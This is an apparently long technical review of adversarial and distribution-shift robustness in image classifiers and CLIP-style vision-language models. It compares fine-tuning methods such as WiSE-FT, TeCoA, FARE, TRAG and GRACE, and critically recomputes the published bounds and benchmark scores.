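The ImageNet network had a sensitivity of 1.27 on ImageNet itself. On Intel Image, its sensitivity was about twice as high, and most of its robustness remained after linear probing. On Fashion-MNIST, its sensitivity was 42 times as high as on ImageNet, and no robustness remained, even against changes of a single brightness step. Nern and colleagues attribute this to the large shift from ImageNet photographs to enlarged low-resolution pictures. Adversarial training had made the features stable around images like those it used, but not around all images.

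### Where the bound stops helping

The bound guarantees a maximum rise in loss, but the actual rise can be much smaller. For the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10, the largest weight norm was 4.4, so the loss could rise by at most $2\times4.4\times0.98\approx8.6$. It rose by 0.74. The test for single images certified only 13.4% of the images, while 42.2% withstood the attack. So when the sensitivity is high, the theory doesn't determine whether the classifier is robust.

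Sensitivity also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature and halving the final layer's weights would leave the classifier unchanged but double $A$. So $A$ is suitable for comparing datasets on one network, but not for ranking different networks.

The most important limitation is that full fine-tuning changes the features, so the earlier measurement no longer applies. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised the CIFAR-100 network's sensitivity from 0.98 to 8.9 and nearly eliminated its robustness. Fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST lowered the ImageNet network's sensitivity from 53.2 to 9.0 and raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 63.5%, without any adversarial training on the new task. Training the final layer first and then all the weights raised robust accuracy further, to 73.9%. Fine-tuning can therefore destroy robustness when the frozen features already suit the new images, and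 restore some of it when they don't.

It is easier to predict which networks will be more robust on a new task than how much robustness any one of them will keep. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ResNets pretrained with and without labels and found that their vulnerability on ImageNet correlated strongly with their vulnerability after linear probing. Under one type of attack, MoCoV3, which learns without labels, lost 54% of its accuracy on ImageNet and 56% after linear probing. Users who need robustness on a very different task can run adversarial training on the new data, but *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports clean accuracies below 5% in extreme cases when the starting model isn't robust.

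### A case where robustness provably carries over

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (October 2026) proved that a model can acquire robustness once and apply it to new tasks without further adversarial training. The model adapts by in-context learning, in which it receives labelled examples in its input and classifies a new example without changing its weights. The labelled examples are clean, and the attacker may alter only the new one.

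Each task has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and its inputs are

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma).$$

The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ are the same for all tasks, while $U$ is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection) that differs from task to task. The model has to work out from the examples which directions matter. For an $\ell_2$ attack, the best possible classifier weights the features by

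$$U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ is 0 without an attack and grows with the budget.

A two-feature example shows what $\tau$ does. The first feature has mean 1 and variance 1. The second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01, so it is small but very reliable. The attack budget is 0.54, which corresponds to $\tau=1$.

| Best classifier for | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
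|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 1 | 20 | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attacked data | 0.5 | 0.2 | 86% | 69% |

The clean classifier depends on a signal that the attacker can easily reverse, while the robust classifier loses some accuracy by relying on the larger signal. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to find the clean classifier for each new task, and adversarial pretraining teaches it to find the robust one.

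Kumano proves that, after adversarial pretraining on $T$ tasks with $N$ examples each, robust error on any task in the family exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{T}+1/N$. This gap disappears only if both $T$ and $N$ grow. After ordinary pretraining, a fixed gap remains even with unlimited data, unless all the directions that carry signal have the same variance, in which case the clean and robust classifiers point the same way.

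The theorem assumes that the attacker's budget is smaller than the length of $\mu$, so the attacker can't cancel the whole signal. The transformer uses linear attention, a simplified form of the usual mechanism, and needs at least one layer for each distinct variance among the directions with signal. Each layer lets it apply $\Sigma$ once more when it builds the weights. The result also assumes that training finds the best weights within a bounded range. Kumano proves this for gradual training only in a two-layer case where most of the weights are fixed.

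The theorem's strongest assumption is that every task shares $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. New tasks are then rotated versions of old ones, with the same balance of strong and weak signals. Nothing guarantees this for ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the collapse Nern and colleagues found.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention on two-class tasks from real photographs, and tested them on classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The test classes came from the same dataset as the pretraining classes, so these experiments are closer to the theorem's conditions than tests on a different kind of image would be.

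## Can one vision-language model have all three kinds of robustness?

None of the methods below has yet produced a vision-language model (one that relates images to text) that is robust to attacks, corruptions and natural shifts. CLIP is unusually accurate under natural shifts but has almost no resistance to attacks. Training it on attacked images gives it some resistance, but usually makes it much less accurate on shifted photographs. Methods from 2026 greatly reduce this loss, but they still lose accuracy on the hardest photographs, and their main comparisons leave out corruptions.

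### CLIP before any fine-tuning

CLIP encodes an image as a vector $r$ and the description of each class $k$ as a vector $s_k$, all scaled to length 1. The probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(r\cdot s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(r\cdot s_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant from pretraining. The text vectors take the place of a trained final layer, so no step fits the classifier to ImageNet's photographs.

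According to Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, zero-shot CLIP was the first model with substantial effective robustness on all five of the usual natural shifts. The version they studied scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 77.2% on ImageNet-A, whose photographs had all fooled ResNet-50 networks. (Its pretraining data may contain similar images, which complicates the comparison.)

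In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller CLIP model on 14 classification tasks. The model's average accuracy fell from 62.0% on clean images to 0.05% under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255, which allows a change of at most one brightness step per pixel value.

These results are compatible because natural shifts don't depend on the model, while an attacker searches for the change that moves $r$ furthest from the right text. Ordinary CLIP training doesn't limit that movement. On 256 ImageNet photographs, attacks turned CLIP's image vectors by an average of about 34 degrees. Xing and colleagues' adversarial fine-tuning reduced the average to about 7 degrees.

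### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet improves its ImageNet accuracy but can undo part of its advantage under natural shifts. Wortsman and colleagues found a simple remedy, WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original model, $\theta_0$, and the fine-tuned one, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1.$$

The table gives their accuracies in per cent, with $\alpha=0.5$ for WiSE-FT.

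| Test set | Zero-shot | New final layer only | All weights fine-tuned | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

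Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 but lowered it on the other four. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports the same pattern for a smaller CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 63.4% to 75.9%, while its average accuracy over five distribution shifts fell from 48.7% to 44.2%.

Averaging is easiest to understand when only the final layer changes, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Suppose that, for a drawing of a banana, the original model scores "banana" 8 and "lemon" 3, while the fine-tuned model scores them 4 and 6. The averages are 6 for "banana" and 4.5 for "lemon", so the combined model picks "banana", the choice of the more confident model. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model was generally more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so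 the combined model tended to follow whichever was more accurate on each kind of image.

This explanation no longer applies exactly when all the layers change. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually gives a useless network. Here, though, the fine-tuned model started from the original, and accuracy stayed high along the straight line between their weights. Why this happens is still an open question.

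Averaging also makes the result depend less on training settings. Two learning rates gave accuracies 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under distribution shift, so someone who tuned only on ImageNet could easily choose the worse one.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned image classifiers that had been pretrained on large datasets and measured effective robustness after every pass through the data. It rose until partway through fine-tuning and then faded, in most cases to nothing. Networks trained from random weights never had a significant amount. While effective robustness faded, accuracy on shifted data still improved, but by less than the gain in standard accuracy would predict. For fully fine-tuned CLIP, by contrast, accuracy on most shifts ended lower than it began. None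 of the several methods Andreassen and colleagues tried preserved much effective robustness at high standard accuracy.

### Training on attacked images: TeCoA and FARE

Weight averaging gives no protection against attacks, because neither of the two models has any. Two methods that train CLIP's image encoder on attacked images, TeCoA and FARE, are the usual starting points for adding it. Both leave the text encoder unchanged. With $g_\theta$ for the image encoder being trained and $g_0$ for the original, they minimise

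$$\text{TeCoA:}\quad \mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)$$

$$\text{FARE:}\quad \mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|g_\theta(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|_2^2$$

TeCoA (Mao and colleagues, 2023) pulls the attacked image towards the text for its class and away from the other texts. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains that this is meant to preserve the match between images and text, which zero-shot classification needs and standard adversarial training breaks. But TeCoA protects that match only for the classes in its training set. FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), uses no labels or text. It keeps the attacked image's features close to those the original CLIP gave the clean image. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) describes FARE's approach as a way to avoid TeCoA's overfitting.

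The next table compares them in three studies that used CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that splits images into patches 32 pixels wide. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then average robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Study | Budget | Tasks | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | 1/255 | 14 | 62.0 / 0.05 | 51.4 / 32.2 | 59.5 / 21.0 |
| Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* | 2/255 | 16 | 65.6 / 0.4 | 49.2 / 26.3 | 57.1 / 29.3 |
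| Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness* | 4/255 | 8 | 59.3 / 0 | 38.8 / 20.8 | 44.7 / 19.0 |

FARE keeps more clean accuracy than TeCoA in all three studies, but which method is more accurate under attack varies between them. The studies used different tasks, attacks and training settings, and the settings matter a lot. *Robust CLIP* reports that TeCoA became much better after retuning. So these results don't establish which method resists attacks better.

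Cui and colleagues explain the difference between the approaches geometrically. If an image's features drift by $\Delta$, its similarity to a text $s$ changes by $s\cdot\Delta$. FARE penalises drift equally in every direction, whether or not the drift affects any likely description. Other methods, such as PMG-AFT, instead keep the model's class probabilities close to the original ones. For small drifts, the cost of changing those probabilities is about

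$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\big((s_i-s_j)\cdot\Delta\big)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the original model gives class $i$. Suppose it gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a banana and 9% of being a lemon. The banana–lemon pair then has a weight of 0.081. Two classes with a 0.01% chance each have a weight of $10^{-8}$, so the method hardly penalises drift that confuses them. If a later task involves classes that aren't on the list, it may not protect the distinctions between them at all.

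Their own method, TRAG, penalises image drift more strongly along directions that are likely to matter for many texts. It finds these directions by making small changes to the text encoder's inputs around each of 1,000 class names and measuring where the text vectors move most. Under attack, TRAG's image features drifted further than FARE's (a squared distance of 0.27 against 0.19), yet TRAG kept 46% of the original model's correct answers and FARE kept 40%. The direction of drift therefore matters as well as the distance, but it isn't the main reason for TRAG's better scores. When Cui and colleagues replaced TRAG's penalty with a uniform one and kept the rest of the training, including the labels, robust accuracy fell only from 35.1% to 34.4%. FARE, which doesn't use labels, scored 29.3%.

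### GRACE: the three goals together

In March 2026, Chopra and colleagues proposed GRACE, a fine-tuning method intended to improve ImageNet accuracy, keep accuracy under natural shifts and resist attacks. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with GRACE and nine other methods. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of these methods. The three shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. "Hard photographs" is the average of ImageNet-A and a related set, ImageNet-A-Plus. The attacks had a budget of 4/255.

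| Method | ImageNet | Three shifts | Hard photographs | ImageNet, attacked | Three shifts, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 63.4 | 55.6 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 56.0 | 25.8 | 0 | 0 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2 | 56.1 | 36.2 | 0 | 0 |
| TeCoA | 52.5 | 37.2 | 7.5 | 24.4 | 17.3 |
| FARE | 47.4 | 38.5 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 12.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2 | 41.6 | 10.6 | 26.8 | 18.9 |
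| GRACE | 74.2 | 54.4 | 22.7 | 25.4 | 20.6 |

GRACE improves on TeCoA mostly in clean accuracy. Its ImageNet accuracy is 22 points higher, but its accuracy under attack is only one point higher, so a smaller share of its correct answers stays correct under attack (34%, compared with 46% for TeCoA). On ImageNet and the three shifts, GRACE comes within about two points of ordinary fine-tuning, and no other adversarial method in the table comes close to that. On hard photographs, it scores 12.6 points below the original CLIP. Ordinary fine-tuning loses 9.5 points there, so most of that loss also occurs when the model is fine-tuned without attacks.

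For each batch, GRACE works as follows:

1. Keep CLIP's own weights frozen and train only small added matrices (LoRA).
2. Compute the ordinary classification loss on the clean images, then attack the images with PGD.
3. Perturb the model's weights as well, in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images. Layers where the loss curves most sharply get a more flexible perturbation.
4. Compute three feature vectors for each image: clean, attacked, and with perturbed weights. Penalise the volume of the box that the three vectors span.
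5. Update the added matrices to reduce all these losses together.

Step 3 favours flat regions of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss only slightly. Step 4 is meant to keep the three feature vectors close together.

### How far GRACE's theory goes

Chopra and colleagues derive these steps from an upper bound on the model's worst average loss over ordinary, shifted and attacked data:

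$$\hat R_{\mathrm{ID}}+\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}+\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla^2R)+\max_{s,t}d(\mathcal{D}_s,\mathcal{D}_t)+\lambda^*.$$

The terms of the bound are the training loss, the distance from the pretrained weights, a term for statistical confidence, the curvature of the loss, the largest difference between two kinds of data, and the lowest error one model could reach on all of them. $n$ is the number of training images, $\sigma$ is the size of a random change to the weights, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails.

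The proof doesn't fully support this formula. Its last line omits $n$ from the distance term, which makes that term over a million times larger for ImageNet. The curvature term comes from expanding the left-hand side of an inequality, so moving it to the right should reverse its sign. The bound is better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

The measurements support the theory only in part, because distance from the pretrained weights can't fully explain the loss of zero-shot accuracy. Chopra and colleagues report that models whose weights moved by more than 30% of their original size lost over 15% of their zero-shot accuracy. But ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 38%, and average accuracy on the eight zero-shot tasks fell only from 59.3% to 57.2%. PMG-AFT moved them by 13%, yet accuracy fell to 45.2%.

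The volume penalty can also miss the effect of an attack. Three vectors span no volume when they lie in one plane, so if the clean and weight-perturbed features coincide, the penalty is practically zero no matter how far the attacked features have moved.

GRACE trains without shifted images and uses the weight perturbations as a substitute. To support this, Chopra and colleagues show that shifted images and perturbed weights move CLIP's features by similar distances, 6.6 and 6.9. This is weak support because the two changes could move the features equally far in different directions.

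GRACE's success may come partly from changing less of the model, which recovers much of the lost clean accuracy even without GRACE's other steps. In the paper's comparison with other lightweight methods, TeCoA's ImageNet accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.0% when it trained only LoRA matrices. PMG-AFT reached 70.0% when it trained a few extra inputs to the transformer (visual prompts) instead of the whole image encoder.

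### Recomputing the summary scores

Chopra and colleagues summarise each method with an "average adversarial" and an "average OOD" score. Both mix different things. The adversarial score is the mean of four accuracies:

$$\tfrac14\big(\text{attacked ImageNet}+\text{attacked three shifts}+\text{attacked zero-shot tasks}+\text{hard photographs}\big).$$

The hard photographs in the last term are not attacked, so CLIP scores $35.3/4=8.8$ even though its accuracy under attack is practically zero. The formula reproduces every row except ordinary fine-tuning, which should be 6.5 instead of the printed 8.95. The OOD score is the mean of the three-shift average and accuracy on eight zero-shot tasks, such as recognising flowers or car models, so it combines new kinds of picture with new classes.

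The next table separates them. The third column averages only the three scores under attack, and the last column averages clean accuracy over all five shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Method | Published adversarial score | Attacks only | Published OOD score | Five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 8.8 | 0 | 57.4 | 47.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.0 | 0 | 56.6 | 43.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 9.0 | 0 | 58.1 | 48.1 |
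| TeCoA | 17.5 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 25.3 |
| FARE | 13.4 | 15.2 | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 19.6 | 22.6 | 43.4 | 29.2 |
| GRACE | 22.4 | 22.4 | 57.0 | 41.7 |

The published scores understate both GRACE's gain under attack and its loss under natural shift. Against attacks alone, GRACE gains 22 points over the original CLIP, compared with 13.6 on the mixed score, and it no longer leads PMG-AFT. It is within half a point of CLIP on the OOD scores but nearly 6 points behind on the five shifted sets. GRACE still offers the best combination in the table, since it resists attacks about as well as PMG-AFT and is 12 points more accurate on shifted images.

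Averages over tasks also hide how much the protection varies. Under attack, GRACE labelled 56.0% of images correctly on STL-10, a set with ten broad classes, but only 1.9% on car models and 0.7% on aircraft.

The pattern was similar on CLIP ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches. GRACE was slightly more accurate than the original CLIP on the three shifts (63.1% against 62.6%), and under attack it beat PMG-AFT by about a point on average. However, its accuracy on hard photographs fell from 52.5% to 34.0%.

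All the accuracies under attack were measured with APGD-CE, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the true robust accuracies may be lower. The difference can be large. At 1/255, Xing and colleagues' version of another method, TGA-ZSR, scored 37.9% against PGD but 0.07% against the full AutoAttack. Cui and colleagues trained their own version and measured 29.3% at twice the budget with two of AutoAttack's attacks, so the near-zero score may be specific to one implementation.

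### Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss

TeCoA trains CLIP as an ImageNet classifier, which differs from CLIP's original training. Xing and colleagues instead continue the original training with attacked images. Their method, AdvFLYP, takes 256 image-text pairs from the web, perturbs all the images together to raise CLIP's contrastive loss, then updates the image encoder to match each attacked image with its own text. A fuller version also adds a penalty when an attacked image's features or predictions move away from those of the clean image or of the original CLIP.

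The table gives average accuracy over 14 tasks, in per cent, with AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (ImageNet labels) | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| Contrastive loss, ImageNet labels | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| PMG-AFT (ImageNet labels) | 54.3 | 33.9 |
| AdvFLYP (a million web pairs) | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8 | 37.7 |

The contrastive loss alone made almost no difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from richer text. When a second model wrote a description of every ImageNet photograph, training on those descriptions with both penalties gave 36.9% accuracy under attack, less than a point below the result with web images. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point to a related weakness of short labels. They attacked images of six kinds of animal using the template "A photo of a …" and measured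 each image's similarity to more detailed descriptions of its class. By one such measure, only 64.8% of the attacks lowered the similarity. Their method trains on attacks against several descriptions at once, and they report average robust accuracy at least 3.85% higher than that of earlier methods.

Better text doesn't restore CLIP's accuracy under natural shifts. Over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, the original CLIP averaged 41.9% on clean images, compared with 33.3% for AdvFLYP with both penalties and 32.7% for PMG-AFT. On ImageNet-A, AdvFLYP lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 13.3%. GRACE is also weak on hard photographs, but AdvFLYP was trained on web images, so fitting ImageNet too closely can't be the only cause of this weakness.

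### Larger models and missing tests

Cui and colleagues published the newest large comparison in October 2026, and it covers bigger encoders. The results below are averages over 16 datasets at a budget of 2/255, again with clean accuracy before robust accuracy.

| Encoder | TeCoA | FARE | TRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 49.2 / 26.3 | 57.1 / 29.3 | 59.6 / 35.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 53.4 / 30.2 | 60.3 / 32.7 | 63.0 / 39.1 |
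| CLIP ViT-L/14 (largest) | 64.1 / 40.0 | 69.1 / 45.0 | 70.8 / 49.5 |

Larger encoders scored higher on both measures with every method. Training and testing ViT-B/32 with TRAG at a larger perturbation budget, 4/255, lowered its averages to 54.6% and 22.2%.

TRAG also keeps much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings. With ViT-B/32 at 2/255, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 71.2% on ImageNet and from 40.8% to 41.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, but fell from 66.3% to 61.5% on ImageNet-R. Under attack, accuracy was 41.5% on ImageNet, 22.7% on ImageNet-Sketch and 34.3% on ImageNet-R. The 16 datasets don't include ImageNet-A or ObjectNet, where AdvFLYP lost the most accuracy, so the results don't show whether TRAG avoids that loss.

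Systems that use CLIP's image encoder can inherit its resistance to attack. Cui and colleagues put adversarially trained encoders into LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, without retraining the rest. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions, the version with TeCoA's encoder answered 65.6% correctly on clean images and 40.9% under a strong ensemble of attacks. The version with FARE's encoder scored 67.9% and 50.7%, and the version with TRAG's scored 69.3% and 51.1%. FARE's large advantage over TeCoA fits the geometric account, because a language model uses far more of an image's features than matching the image to a list of class names does.

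The evidence is thinnest on corruptions. Chopra and colleagues and Xing and colleagues report no results for noise, blur or fog, and Cui and colleagues report none in their main experiments. Accuracy on drawings or rephotographed objects doesn't measure robustness to corruptions. Networks adversarially trained from scratch are weak in fog and low contrast. An adversarially fine-tuned CLIP could have the same weakness, and an average over ImageNetV2, renditions and sketches would not reveal it.

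## Do architecture and pretraining decide which kinds of robustness a model has?

Architecture and pretraining both affect robustness, but neither alone determines which kinds a model has. Two networks with the same architecture can differ several-fold in their resistance to attacks because of their pretraining. More pretraining data usually improves accuracy under natural shifts, although full fine-tuning on a small dataset can destroy that gain. More data doesn't reliably help against attacks. Claims that transformers or convolutional networks are more robust depend heavily on which downloadable weights a study compared.

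A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so each layer combines neighbouring pixels. A transformer uses attention, which lets each patch of the image use information from any other. Hybrid models use both convolution and attention. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, which makes it more like a convolutional network. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows features of transformers, such as wider filters and fewer normalisation layers.

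### Forty backbones under adversarial fine-tuning

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares many pretrained networks after adversarial fine-tuning on small datasets. Its design combines:

- 40 pretrained backbones, with 5 to 90 million parameters;
- two losses, standard adversarial training and TRADES, both with $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 4/255;
- three ways of adapting the backbone: training all the weights for 50 passes through the data, training all the weights for 5 passes, or training only the final layer for 50 passes;
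- six datasets with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each, covering aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, land use and general objects.

This gives 1,440 fine-tuned networks. Each was tested on clean images, on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, and on corruptions of medium severity, for 7,200 measurements in all. The listed corruptions do not include fog, on which adversarial training tends to hurt performance.

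The summed score adds a configuration's accuracies over the six datasets and five tests, so a perfect score is 30. The best was 19.79, a mean accuracy of 66%. The table converts some of these scores to mean percentage accuracies, for networks with all weights trained for 50 passes with TRADES. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images.

| Backbone | Type | Pretraining | Mean accuracy |
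|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | ImageNet-21k labels | 66.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | CLIP, two billion image-text pairs | 64.7 |
| CoAtNet-2 | hybrid | ImageNet-12k labels | 62.9 |
| Swin-B | transformer | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet labels | 60.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | adversarial training on ImageNet | 55.4 |
| ViT-B | transformer | CLIP, then ImageNet labels | 50.8 |
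| ViT-B | transformer | ImageNet-21k labels | 30.7 |
| ViT-B | transformer | DINO, ImageNet without labels | 17.8 |

Convolutional networks came first on all six datasets. But Swin-B, a transformer, scores much closer to the best ConvNeXt than to the plain ViT-B. The ViT-B's score ranges from 18% to 51% depending on its pretraining. The choice between convolution and attention therefore explains only part of the ranking.

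The other two ways of adapting a backbone worked far less well. The best mean accuracy was 26% after five passes over the training data and 30% when only the final layer was trained. The best long run scored 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. (The paper says 61% and 53% higher, but those are the percentages by which the other two scores fall below it.) Adversarially pretrained backbones took the top three places in both rankings. With batches of 1,042 images, five passes amount to only about five weight updates on the flower dataset and 35 on the car dataset, so a backbone that already resists attacks has an obvious advantage.

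That advantage is less general than it appears from the rankings. The next table compares ordinary and adversarial pretraining on ImageNet for the same architecture, with TRADES as the fine-tuning loss. DeiT-S is a small transformer. Each cell gives mean accuracy after ordinary pretraining, then after adversarial pretraining.

| Backbone | All weights, 50 passes | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|
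| ResNet-50 | 29.6 / 32.8 | 10.3 / 16.6 |
| DeiT-S | 22.9 / 44.0 | 9.9 / 23.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0 / 49.0 | 14.6 / 25.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7 / 55.4 | 18.7 / 11.3 |
| ViT-B | 41.7 / 30.9 | 14.5 / 5.8 |

When only the final layer was trained, adversarial pretraining helped the three medium-sized networks but lowered the mean accuracy of the two large ones. This may be partly because every configuration had the same 140 minutes of computation for tuning, which allows fewer trials for a large network. The robust ConvNeXt-B still comes sixth in the published ranking, which adds up places instead of accuracies.

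TRADES did better than standard adversarial training overall, and all top ten configurations after long fine-tuning used it. For the winning ConvNeXt-B, it raised mean accuracy from 53% to 66%. TRADES's overall advantage weakens another of the paper's findings, that robust backbones benefit from switching to a different loss for fine-tuning, because all the robust backbones had been trained with standard adversarial training and switching meant using TRADES.

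### What the correlation between tests shows

To see whether networks that do well on one test also do well on the others, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses the mean absolute correlation. For each dataset, it ranks the configurations on each of the five tests, computes the rank correlation $\rho_{kl}$ for every pair of tests, and averages the absolute values:

$$\mathrm{MAC}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k<l}|\rho_{kl}|.$$

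The paper then averages over the six datasets. After long fine-tuning, the average was 0.795 across all 80 configurations, 0.871 for hybrids, 0.816 for transformers, 0.740 for convolutional networks and 0.714 for adversarially pretrained backbones. The paper interprets the high average for hybrids as a sign of more uniform robustness.

The measure can't support that reading by itself. It uses absolute values, so a correlation of −0.8 between two tests, where the best networks on one tend to be the worst on the other, counts the same as +0.8. Chance also raises the average in small groups. Four configurations in random order would average 0.5, and one of the paper's groups, with a mean of 0.837, contains only four.

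Clean accuracy is also one of the five tests, so it enters four of the ten pairs directly and can influence the other six. Suppose that two robustness scores, $a$ and $b$, have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.9 with clean accuracy, $c$. The correlation that remains after removing the effect of clean accuracy is

$$\frac{\rho_{ab}-\rho_{ac}\rho_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ac}^2)(1-\rho_{bc}^2)}}=\frac{0.8-0.81}{0.19}\approx-0.05.$$

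A high mean correlation could therefore arise just because some configurations learned the task well and others hardly learned it. Mean accuracy ranged from 16% to 63% among the hybrids, but only from 26% to 55% among the adversarially pretrained backbones. A wider range of accuracy tends to produce higher correlations, which could account for some of the difference between the two groups' correlations.

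### Why studies disagree about transformers

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 ImageNet models on attacks, corruptions and natural distribution shifts in the ARES-Bench benchmark. The table shows some of the study's adversarially trained networks. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
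|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | older convolutional | 42 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | newer convolutional | 48 | 77.3 | 54.3 |
| Swin-S | transformer, local attention | 47 | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| ViT-B | plain transformer | 83 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | newer convolutional | 84 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Swin-B | transformer, local attention | 84 | 76.6 | 57.3 |

ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-S, two convolutional networks of similar size, differ by 12 points, while ConvNeXt and Swin are almost level. Whether a comparison favours transformers or convolution will therefore depend on whether it sets Swin against ResNets or ConvNeXt against plain ViTs. Among the largest networks, Swin-L beat ConvNeXt-L by only 62.3% to 60.1%. Liu and colleagues attacked 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. They attribute the robustness of Swin and ConvNeXt to modern design features that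 the two share, rather than to attention itself.

Wenzel and colleagues' fine-tuning study, which found that corruption scores add little to standard accuracy, also ranked nine architectures by average error on shifted data. The error was 36.4% for DeiT, 37.1% for Swin, 38.4% for ViT-B, 40.6% for ResNet-50 and 44.3% for DenseNet. The top three were all transformers, but the study didn't include ConvNeXt. ViT-B and ResNet-50 had the same in-distribution error, 12.4%, so general accuracy alone doesn't explain the two-point gap between them on shifted data. The gap could still come from pretraining, because ViT-B was pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

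In *Battle of the Backbones*, Goldblum, Souri and colleagues used more than 1,500 training runs to compare pretrained models on classification, object detection, image retrieval and natural distribution shifts. A ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k came first overall, ahead of a newer version of Swin and a CLIP ViT-B. They tested no network larger than ConvNeXt-B except the one from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and they warn that transformers might come first at larger sizes.

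The amount of pretraining data explains some of the disagreement. Among Goldblum and colleagues' models, overall performance correlated with pretraining dataset size at 0.72 for plain vision transformers, but only 0.33 for convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues' results fit this, since the gap between their convolutional ConvNeXt-L and transformer ViT-L disappeared with more pretraining data. Over ten test sets, three of which closely resemble ordinary ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L averaged 51.0% and ViT-L 35.4% after training on ImageNet alone, but both averaged 57.4% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

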